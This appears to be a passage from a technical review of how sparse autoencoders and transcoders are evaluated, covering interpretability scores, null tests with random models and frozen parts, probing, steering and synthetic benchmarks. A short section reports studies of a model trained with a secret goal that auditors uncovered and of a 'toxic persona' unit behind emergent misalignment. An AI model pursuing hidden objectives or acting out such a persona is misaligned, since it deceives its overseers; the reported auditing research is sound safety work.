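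Below that point, the results suggest that no single level of sparsity is best for interpretability. A likely reason is that codes with few active units tend to learn narrow units tied to particular phrases, codes with more active units also have room for broad properties such as sentiment, and people can name both kinds of unit.

Gao and colleagues also tested descriptions and reconstruction together by using the token patterns to predict every unit's activation, decoding the result and feeding it back into GPT-2 Small. The model's predictions were better than with a description based on pairs of adjacent tokens, and improved with larger and sparser autoencoders. For GPT-4, the researchers concede that many units are still not monosemantic enough when judged by random activations instead of the strongest ones.

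### SAEBench and the choice of design

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) compared seven designs on eight measures, using over 200 autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK best preserved the language model's predictions, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (a variant of the L1 penalty) and plain ReLU. This ranking did not hold on the other measures.

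A Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs each input several times, first from a small set of units, then from a larger set that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early units therefore have to learn general features. This design came fifth on the list above but did best on five of the eight measures, mostly those that test whether concepts have their own units.

One of these measures is absorption. A unit for words starting with S might be active on 95% of them and inactive on the rest, because more specific units encode the first letter of those words instead. Sparsity encourages this because a unit for "snake" can also encode that the word starts with S, so only one unit needs to be active instead of two. Absorption is a problem for anyone who relies on the unit's description, since the unit can be inactive even when the property is present.

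As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 units, automated interpretability scores generally rose, but absorption got worse for every design (only slightly for Matryoshka). Both can happen because narrower units are easier to describe individually, even when a broad concept is scattered among them.

The accuracy of one-unit probes differed little between the designs. Every design beat the best single coordinate of the residual stream, which had an accuracy of 0.65. Large ReLU autoencoders with an L0 above 200 did best overall, although this design was the worst at reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. The advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders at separating concepts also appeared on Gemma-2-2B but not on the smaller Pythia-160M, which may represent the tested concepts poorly.

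Transcoders may be a better design than autoencoders by the usual interpretability scores. A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reproducing its input. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, transcoder units had higher detection and fuzzing scores than sparse autoencoder units, and their descriptions were more accurate for weak activations.

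### Does the strength of an activation mean anything?

A description of a unit usually covers when it is active but not how strongly, so it misses any information carried by the exact strength. Quirke and colleagues tested for such information by setting each of the k surviving activations to 1, so that a unit is either on or off. Their main experiments used transcoders on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model.

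An ordinary unit shows why they were worried. In the top 70% of its activation range, it responded to documentation inside Python code, but its weaker activations came from many kinds of text.

On fuzzing, the binary units scored at least as high as ordinary ones when every unit counted equally, but often slightly lower when Quirke and colleagues weighted units by how often they are active. A few frequently active units with low scores can pull the weighted average down. For example, if 99 units score 0.9 and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, and one unit scores 0.5 and is active on half of all tokens, the plain average is 0.90 but the weighted average is 0.57.

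Some units of the binary transcoder were active very often and in no recognizable pattern. One was active on more than half of all tokens, while no unit of the ordinary transcoder was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the uninterpretable information had moved from weak activations into these frequently active units.

A unit's on-or-off state seems to carry much of the information needed to probe for a concept. In a sparse probing test, the binary units scored higher in three of the four layers, with 66.9 compared to 60.3 in one of them. But reconstruction got worse, so activation strength isn't just noise.

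They also grouped ordinary units by interpretability score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and removed one group at a time. Removing each group damaged the language model by nearly the same amount, except for the two groups with very high scores. So for most units, the score is a weak indicator of how much the unit matters to the model.

### Units from vision models

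Human ratings are more common for vision models, where a person can judge a unit at a glance, but a test can make units seem more interpretable than they are. In a common format, people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that hardly activate it, then choose which of two new images also activates it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should have reduced accuracy to chance (50%). People were still right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, presumably because the weakly activating images showed what the unit did not respond to.

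Colin and colleagues trained k-sparse autoencoders with k = 38 on six vision models. They asked people to click on the part of a new image where they expected a unit to be active, or to describe the unit in their own words, and analyzed about 13,400 answers from 377 participants. A click scores 50 if it lands on a spot with average activation and 100 if it is the best possible click.

The median score was 86 for a model trained to classify labeled images, and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of the same size (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP). These scores are all well above 50, so people could learn something about the units from examples. But the scores don't describe a typical unit, because the researchers chose the units that mattered most for classifying particular images and excluded any that were active on more than 10% of image patches.

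Units were easier to interpret in models where activity was concentrated in a small part of the image, with a correlation of 0.91 across only six models. People were most confident about DINOv2's units, which had the lowest clicking score, so confidence was a poor measure of interpretability.

The study compares models with each other, not autoencoder units with neurons, so it doesn't show how much sparse coding helped. It also assumes that the units are monosemantic, which is hard to check because researchers don't agree on how to measure it. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows that one popular score, the average similarity of the images that activate a unit, depends heavily on which network measures the similarity. CLIP gives high scores partly because it represents all images as fairly similar, with an average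 cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.07 for DINOv3.

For medical images, models have mostly replaced people as judges of interpretability. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on representations of about 910,000 CT and MRI images. A vision-language model described each unit, and a separate copy of it then had to pick the right description out of five. It chose correctly for 83 of 100 units from DINOv3 and 70 of 100 from a biomedical model, where guessing would give 20. The test used the 100 units whose top images showed the most consistent anatomy, and no clinician checked the descriptions.

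### Are the units useful?

Even a unit with an accurate description may not be useful, so researchers have compared sparse codes with simpler tools on practical tasks, with mostly disappointing results.

The natural baseline for detecting a known concept is logistic regression on the whole activation vector, which is much stronger than a single coordinate. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, compares this baseline with probes on autoencoder units across 113 datasets, including cases with little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of standard classifiers did not consistently improve results.

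Probes that combined units across all the tokens of a text at first seemed to outperform an ordinary classifier, but much of this lead disappeared once the classifier could also combine tokens, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026).

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined the most predictive unit for each dataset. The best unit for telling whether a historical figure is male responded to references to women, which makes sense. Other units had wrong automatic descriptions, and some seemed unrelated to the task. A good one-unit probe therefore doesn't prove that the unit represents the concept.

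Steering means changing a model's behavior by editing its activations, for example by adding a unit's dictionary vector. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared steering with prompting and finetuning on two Gemma 2 models. Asking for the behavior in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning, and autoencoders were not competitive. Autoencoders were also worse at detecting concepts than a difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

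Part of the problem may be choosing the wrong units, since a unit that responds to a concept in the text doesn't necessarily make the model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, report that steering worked two to three times better when they kept only units with a clear effect on the output.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar gap in steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen language. A difference in means scored 84.5 when computed directly on activations and 42.3 on autoencoder units. The two methods used different layers, so the sparse code may not account for the whole gap.

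The result that drew the most attention came in March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes on autoencoder units. Training autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others.

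Defenders reply that these tests start from a concept someone already has in mind, usually with labeled examples. A supervised method is trained to detect that concept, so it would be surprising if an autoencoder, which isn't, did better. Peng, Movva and colleagues make this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Kantamneni and colleagues partly disagree, since one can also run an ordinary classifier over a large body of text and read the passages that activate it most. They concede that this reveals only one coarse feature, whereas an autoencoder can break the classifier's evidence into many.

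Work at AI companies includes both kinds of use. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released autoencoders for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, and used selected units to make the models refuse requests. Refusal is a known concept, so this approach should be compared with simpler steering methods.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI set out to discover why a model finetuned on a narrow set of bad answers starts to behave badly in general. They compared unit activations before and after finetuning and found a unit for a "toxic persona". Steering with this unit changed the model's behavior.

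Success at discovery is harder to measure because usually nobody knows what there was to find. Anthropic avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by training a model with a secret goal and asking four teams to uncover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using autoencoders among other methods. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

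## Do trained autoencoders score better than random controls?

An interpretability score is hard to judge without knowing what an autoencoder that had learned nothing of interest would score. Researchers can find out with a null test, in which they remove whatever the score is supposed to reflect, such as training, and compute the score again. If the score barely changes without it, a high score is not evidence that it was there. Chen's rule for answering fuzzing questions without reading the description was a null test.

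A null test can randomize either the language model or the autoencoder. Randomizing the language model, while keeping the text and the autoencoder's training the same, tests whether units reflect something the language model has learned. To test whether the autoencoder has learned anything, one keeps the language model and randomizes the autoencoder. Either test can disqualify a measure but cannot validate it, because a measure that gives random controls low scores may still be bad at comparing trained autoencoders.

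### Autoencoders for random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained k-sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each Pythia model, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

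| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random | Learned |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Before training | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Noise control | Learned | New random noise at every occurrence |

The autoencoders had 64 times as many units as input dimensions, with k = 32. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 units from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

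In the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The random versions' explained variance and similarity between inputs and reconstructions were also mostly closer to the trained version's than to the noise control's. The gap in interpretability between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer models.

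The noise control shows that the scoring procedure doesn't give every autoencoder a high score. The control's activations contain no information about which tokens are in the text, so no description can predict them. In the random models, a token has the same vector every time it occurs, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers, so an autoencoder can still identify the token.

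The two re-randomized versions retain some information from training, because Heap and colleagues gave each random matrix the mean and variance of the trained one. The version from before training, which doesn't have this problem, resembled the trained model somewhat less on the standard measures, especially in the L1 norm of the codes for larger models.

The similarity held when some of the autoencoders were trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and when k and the number of units varied. On the model with a billion parameters, autoencoders with k = 4 and only twice as many units as dimensions reconstructed much worse, but their interpretability scores stayed about the same.

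### What the random models' units respond to

Heap and colleagues' examples suggest that the scores are high because some units respond to a single token regardless of its meaning. One unit from the 6.9-billion-parameter model before training is active on the word "trainers", whether it refers to tennis coaches, training equipment or Asics shoes. Another, from a re-randomized model, is active on the token "lat" in the web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, in "superlativeness" and in the name of the Russian writer Dovlatov.

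Such units are interpretable, since "active on the token *lat*" predicts their behavior well, but recognizing a token requires no learned computation. Ideally, the middle layers of a trained model would also use context to distinguish word senses, such as whether "trainer" means a coach or a shoe.

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues took each unit's most activating passages and calculated what share of the total activation fell on each token. The entropy of these shares is zero if a single token has all the activation, and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and didn't increase in this way.

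High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer. The trained model stood out because some of its units combined high entropy with a good description. For example, a layer 20 unit that responded to pieces of surnames, such as those in Dunham and Jolie, had an entropy of 0.639 and a fuzzing score of 0.900. Five units from early layers of the noise control had similar entropies, between 0.56 and 0.61, but scored only 0.46 to 0.57. In the random models, units with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions.

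Trained and random models therefore differ in a way that the average score doesn't reflect. A high average score is not enough to conclude that an autoencoder has revealed something the model computes. The result doesn't show that the units of trained models are uninterpretable, or that autoencoders find nothing the model learned in training. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim the latter.

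The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that rare things in text, such as unusual words, tend to be meaningful in themselves, whereas a useful chess concept like a knight fork isn't necessarily rare.

### How sparse structure survives random weights

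Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why the activations of a random network suit a sparse autoencoder. One is that the text is already sparse and the network preserves this. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of dictionary vectors, x = Dz, plus a little noise. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

where ε is the noise. The code z is the same as before, and only the dictionary has changed, from D to WD. A random matrix therefore replaces the directions of the features but leaves the pattern of which features occur together, and how often, as it was.

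This argument is incomplete because a real network also has nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues tested it with artificial 256-dimensional data built from 512 features, of which an average of five were active. They passed the data through a small random network with one hidden ReLU layer and trained L1-penalized autoencoders on the network's inputs and outputs. For comparison, they repeated this with Gaussian noise of equal mean and variance.

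At the same explained variance, the artificial data allowed much sparser codes than the noise before both passed through the random network, but only slightly sparser codes afterward. This supports the other explanation, that a random network creates apparent sparsity. GloVe word vectors also became easier to code sparsely after passing through one.

Heap and colleagues leave open how much each explanation contributes in a full language model. The second explanation is a bigger problem for anyone who treats a sparse and accurate code as evidence of superposition, since the outputs looked sparse even when the inputs were noise. But it can't account for the interpretability scores by itself, because the noise control also passed through many nonlinear layers and its units were impossible to describe.

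### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and made part of the autoencoder random. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three controls:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary vectors keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
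- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the encoder learns freely, and each dictionary vector can move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at 0.8 or higher.

Their main experiments trained autoencoders with 73,728 units on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses a single unit, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping unit activations can change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, a successful edit could make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

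| | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

In the automated interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 units from each autoencoder and then judged 100 passages per unit, half of which activated it. The fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.88. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's units scored above 0.7, which doesn't fit Korznikov and colleagues' general description of the frozen variants as nearly as interpretable as trained autoencoders.

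The paper's abstract compares the controls with trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single control achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder. Choosing the best control for each measure is legitimate if every control lacks what that measure is meant to detect, so the argument depends heavily on how random the controls are.

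"Match" also overstates how well the frozen autoencoders did in the wider results. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between trained and frozen autoencoders, covering two layers of Gemma-2-2B, one layer of Llama 3 8B, two autoencoder designs and different random starting directions. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Each comparison used only three runs, so real differences could easily have gone undetected in the rest.

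Some of the near-ties in editing are uninformative because the trained autoencoder also did badly. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama, one control failed completely at reconstruction and probing, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the corresponding trained autoencoder. Layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B was similar, with every score between 0.49 and 0.52. Layer 12 is the only one where the test has much room to distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones.

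### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary autoencoder train. After 5% of training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most dictionary vectors were still close to their initial values. They suspect that autoencoders achieve much of their performance by slightly adjusting random directions rather than discovering new ones.

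They also calculated that the chance of a given feature direction lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 dictionary vectors is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. A soft-frozen dictionary will therefore practically never contain that exact direction. But a dictionary vector can partly represent a feature without matching it exactly, and the permitted movement is large.

In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given target. A cosine of 0.8 allows a vector to turn by about 37 degrees. If it turns straight towards the target, the new cosine is

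0.1 × 0.8 + √(1 − 0.1²) × 0.6 ≈ 0.68

The share of the vector's squared length along the target rises from 1% to 46%. Even a vector that starts perpendicular to the target can reach a cosine of 0.6, almost 30 times the typical size for two random directions in this space. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a lot, and its encoder has no such limit.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table adds the highest cosine a dictionary vector could reach under each limit, calculated in the same way. All the autoencoders in the table started from uniformly random directions, so the frozen decoder's values differ from those above, where the starting directions imitated the covariance of the real activations.

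| Lowest cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a target | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0.1 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Explained variance and editing get worse as the decoder is more tightly constrained, and they drop most at the last step, when it is completely frozen. Editing therefore seems to benefit from learned directions, though a modest amount of learning provides most of the benefit. Korznikov and colleagues instead emphasize how little editing and probing change between 0.8 and 0.95. Probing shows no clear trend once the decoder is constrained at all, and the completely frozen decoder does slightly better on it than the soft-frozen ones.

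### Which part of the autoencoder does each measure test?

A likely reason is that probing doesn't use the decoder. Chanin (2026) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench. He made two damaged copies of a trained JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 units. In one, he shuffled the dictionary vectors among the units, so that each unit kept its activations but added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. In the other, he replaced all the weights with random ones and used a threshold that gave about the same L0 as the original.

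| Measure | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five units | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing with five units, larger suite | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

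Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing or automated interpretability scores, because both depend only on when units are active. These measures therefore test only the encoder, which can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so a good score for a frozen decoder is not very surprising. Such a score shows that an encoder can learn useful activation patterns with a poor dictionary, but it does not show that random units are interpretable.

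The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for these measures, and it did clearly worse than the trained autoencoder on both. The fully random autoencoder also scored lower than the trained one on all six measures. Trained autoencoders therefore beat random ones, at least here, but by less than one might assume from the raw scores. The random autoencoder's probing accuracy was 0.744, which might well be taken as evidence of learning if seen alone.

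Random controls score high in probing because a test that picks the best of tens of thousands of units will find some that correlate with the concept by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues point out. They also consider the objection that testing one unit at a time is unfair because concepts might be spread over small groups of units. With five units, the trained autoencoder's probing accuracy was 0.849, compared with 0.797 for the frozen decoder, 0.731 for the frozen encoder and 0.723 for the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues consider these gaps small, but the gaps are wider than with one unit.

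Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They recommend training all three controls alongside any new design and reporting how far its score differs from theirs on each measure, rather than a single pass or fail. This seems sensible, as long as researchers also consider which part of the autoencoder each measure tests.

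### Comparing units with human annotations

A unit can get a high automated interpretability score by responding to any regularity that a language model can describe. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, instead started with concepts that people had already labeled. These were 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast, from the CUB photo collection, and 80 kinds of everyday object from the COCO photo collection. They trained autoencoders on the image representations of CLIP and DINOv2.

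The first score measures how well units match the labels. A concept may be split among several units, so the method builds a group of up to three. It picks the unit that best matches the labeled images, sets aside the images this unit covers, and looks for another unit to cover the rest. The group counts as active if any of its units is active.

For example, suppose images 1 to 4 show a striped breast. One unit is active for images 1 and 2, and another for images 3, 4 and 5. The units have F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.57 separately, but together they cover all four striped-breast images and one other image, for an F1 of 0.89. The method stops adding units when the F1 no longer improves.

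A unit can match a label well because of a coincidence in the data. The top four images for one unit that matched the label "sports ball" were all tennis pictures, but one of them had neither the label nor a visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, where the generator had removed an object from one picture in each pair.

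The perturbation score measures whether the matched units respond to the change. Suppose the edit turns solid breasts into striped ones in 100 pictures. If the "striped" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, its average change is 0.55. If the "solid" group switches off in 40 and on in 10, its average change is −0.30. The score is the difference:

0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85

A perfect score is 2 for the birds. For the everyday scenes it is 1, because those edits only remove things.

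Both scores separated trained autoencoders from an untrained one and from random activations. The perturbation score fell almost to zero for both controls. Three existing measures did not reliably separate trained autoencoders from the controls. One, based on how similar a unit's most activating images are, hardly changed. Another separated the conditions on COCO but not on CUB. A third, which measures how well the code preserves images' close neighbours, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

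This is good evidence that training brings units closer to concepts that people use. It doesn't contradict the frozen-control results, because an untrained autoencoder is much easier to beat than one with a trainable encoder and a partly trainable decoder. Klotz and colleagues didn't test partly frozen autoencoders or randomized vision models. The trained autoencoders also scored well below supervised classifiers trained on the same representations, so the units captured only part of the available information about the concepts.

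### Larger dictionaries and chance matches

Klotz and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 128 and 4,096 units. The matching score of an untrained autoencoder rose steadily with size, because more units produce more accidental matches. They therefore subtracted the untrained score before comparing sizes. Otherwise, larger autoencoders would score higher even if training contributed nothing.

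After this correction, larger dictionaries often still matched the labels better, but their units did not always respond better to edited images. For k-sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the matching score rose up to 2,048 units, while the perturbation score peaked early and then dropped sharply. On the everyday scenes, the matching score leveled off at around 512 to 1,024 units, and the perturbation score of most designs declined at larger sizes. But Matryoshka autoencoders improved up to 2,048 units.

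Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes are best for interpretability, but this is probably not a rule about absolute size. Interpretability declined less in larger dictionaries with DINOv2, and some Matryoshka autoencoders did best at the largest sizes. On the bird pictures, two designs also reconstructed new images less accurately as size increased, which suggests that the dictionaries were too large for a small dataset. Autoencoders for language models have far more units, but also far more training data.

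### Can the measures compare trained autoencoders?

Researchers mostly use these measures to choose between trained autoencoders, which is harder than telling a trained one from a random one. Chanin's audit covers six measures from SAEBench, and two of them failed. Both involve removing units and observing the effect on classifiers:

- **Spurious correlation removal:** train a classifier on data where two attributes always go together, such as profession and gender, then remove the units most associated with gender and measure how much of the classifier's bias disappears.
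- **Targeted probe perturbation:** remove the units that matter most to a classifier for one profession, and measure how much more this harms that classifier than the classifiers for other professions.

The random autoencoder scored near zero on both measures, so they pass the null test. However, both scores can fall during training, which, taken at face value, would mean that training makes an autoencoder worse. Chanin trained four autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. When the tests removed 500 units, both scores fell as training continued. Spurious correlation removal scores fell for two of the four autoencoders even at the standard setting of ten units.

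He also trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic data with known features and compared each measure with how closely the dictionary matched those features. At the standard setting, targeted probe perturbation had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the closeness of the match. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation was 0.65 with ten units removed but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten removed, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored lower on this measure than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

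Probing did better, and with 16 units its scores had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.87 with true quality on tasks involving features the autoencoders could be expected to learn. But on the easiest tasks, nearly all the trained autoencoders were over 99% accurate, so the scores barely distinguished good autoencoders from excellent ones. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing this way because they require real text or a real language model.

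The most reliable measure was the larger probing suite, which follows Kantamneni and colleagues in using 113 datasets instead of the original five. Repeating the test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds changed its score by only about 0.2%, compared with 39% for targeted probe perturbation at the standard setting.

Automated interpretability scores were fairly stable between runs, but not enough to detect very small differences reliably. Chanin scored one autoencoder repeatedly, using 200 units each time, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.010. Korznikov and colleagues also sampled 200 units. If their scores were similarly noisy, chance could explain the whole difference between the fully trained autoencoder (0.90) and the one with a soft-frozen decoder (0.88).

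Similar designs were hard to tell apart with most of the measures. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder, each from three random starts, and calculated 34 scores for every one. Only seven scores varied clearly more between versions than chance would explain. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from the larger probing suite and one came from causal editing. On several of the other scores, including spurious correlation removal at its standard setting, a different version scored best for each of the three random starts.

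## Do sparse codes recover the true components when these are known?

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers also test autoencoders on synthetic data, which they make by adding up components they chose. These tests favor the autoencoder because every input really is a sparse sum of fixed directions, so a failure is more informative than a success.

### Twenty components out of 3,200

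Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on data with known components. They drew 3,200 random directions of length 1 in 100 dimensions. Each input was the sum of about 20 of these directions, each included independently and scaled by a strength around 1. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, and gave each the correct number of units (3,200) and the correct L0 (20).

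To measure recovery, they took each true component f and found the dictionary vector closest to it:

recovery(f) = the largest cos(f, dⱼ) over all units j

A value of 1 means some unit has exactly the right direction. The cutoff mentioned for a match is 0.8. This is far above chance, since the nearest of 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.35. The measure covers only the dictionary, not whether the unit is active for the right inputs.

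When all components were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200) but still explained about 67% of the variance. With so many vectors in so few dimensions, many different sets of 20 come close to any given input, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the input fairly well without using the true components.

Features in real data vary greatly in frequency, so in a second version of the test the most common components were present in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK now recovered 43% of the components and the other three designs 7 to 9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered components were among the most frequent.

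Autoencoders miss rare components because these hardly affect the training objective. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent tenth of the components accounts for about 63% of all occurrences, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An autoencoder could ignore that half with almost no increase in error. Using the spare units to approximate common inputs a little better reduces the error more.

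Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict limit on the number of active units for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than a limit on the average. This is plausible, but they don't test it separately. TopK's advantage is also a little surprising, because the true number of components varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5, which should suit BatchTopK's more flexible limit better.

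They also call the advantage an artifact of the simplified data, because partly frozen TopK autoencoders did nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. That conclusion seems too strong, because they mainly argue that the measures used on Gemma can't show whether a dictionary is right. If so, the measures can't show that TopK's advantage has disappeared.

The recovery rates probably shouldn't be applied directly to language models, because 100 dimensions is very few for 20 active components. The rough calculation from the section on k-sparse autoencoders gives the interference from 20 components a standard deviation of √(20/100) = 0.45. The largest output among the inactive units would be about 1.5, while a typical active unit's output is 1, so a one-pass encoder would often select the wrong units even with a perfect dictionary. With 40 features in 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation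 was only 0.13. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would be harder still because real features are correlated, but lower interference might make it easier.

### Correlated and nested components

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 components in 768 dimensions, with about 34 components active at a time. Two thirds of the components belong to trees, in which a component can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" requires "dog" and "dog" requires "animal". Components with the same parent are never active together. The components also have weaker correlations throughout, and some are active more often than others.

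The autoencoders had 4,096 units, so at least three quarters of the components had no unit of their own. They were deliberately made too small because dictionaries for language models probably are too. Each unit was then scored as a detector of the component it matched best.

Matryoshka autoencoders did best of the five designs tested, with an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression reached 0.974 on average. Unlike the autoencoders, it was trained with the correct labels, but its score shows that a linear classifier could extract the information. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the autoencoders' lower scores to their design and training, because the features here are linear by construction. The result doesn't show whether features in language models are also linear.

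The autoencoder that reconstructed best was among the worst at finding the true components. It used matching pursuit, which repeatedly selects one unit and subtracts its contribution from the input before selecting the next. When the researchers increased the overlap between vectors by reducing the number of dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its units matched the true components less well. This happened even though selecting units one at a time should help with overlapping vectors, which a one-pass encoder handles badly. The autoencoder was apparently using accidental overlaps to lower the error. A better search for sparse codes is therefore not enough to recover the true components if the dictionary can adapt to that search.

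Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. The table gives the explained variance and the average highest similarity between true and learned components.

| | Explained variance, k = 20 | Similarity, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Similarity, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
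| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK is again the best. Matryoshka comes last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, which didn't include TopK. This may be because Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their smaller dataset, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted the training of several designs, including Matryoshka. BatchTopK's much worse reconstruction than TopK's in the table is also suspicious, since Bussmann found the opposite on language models.

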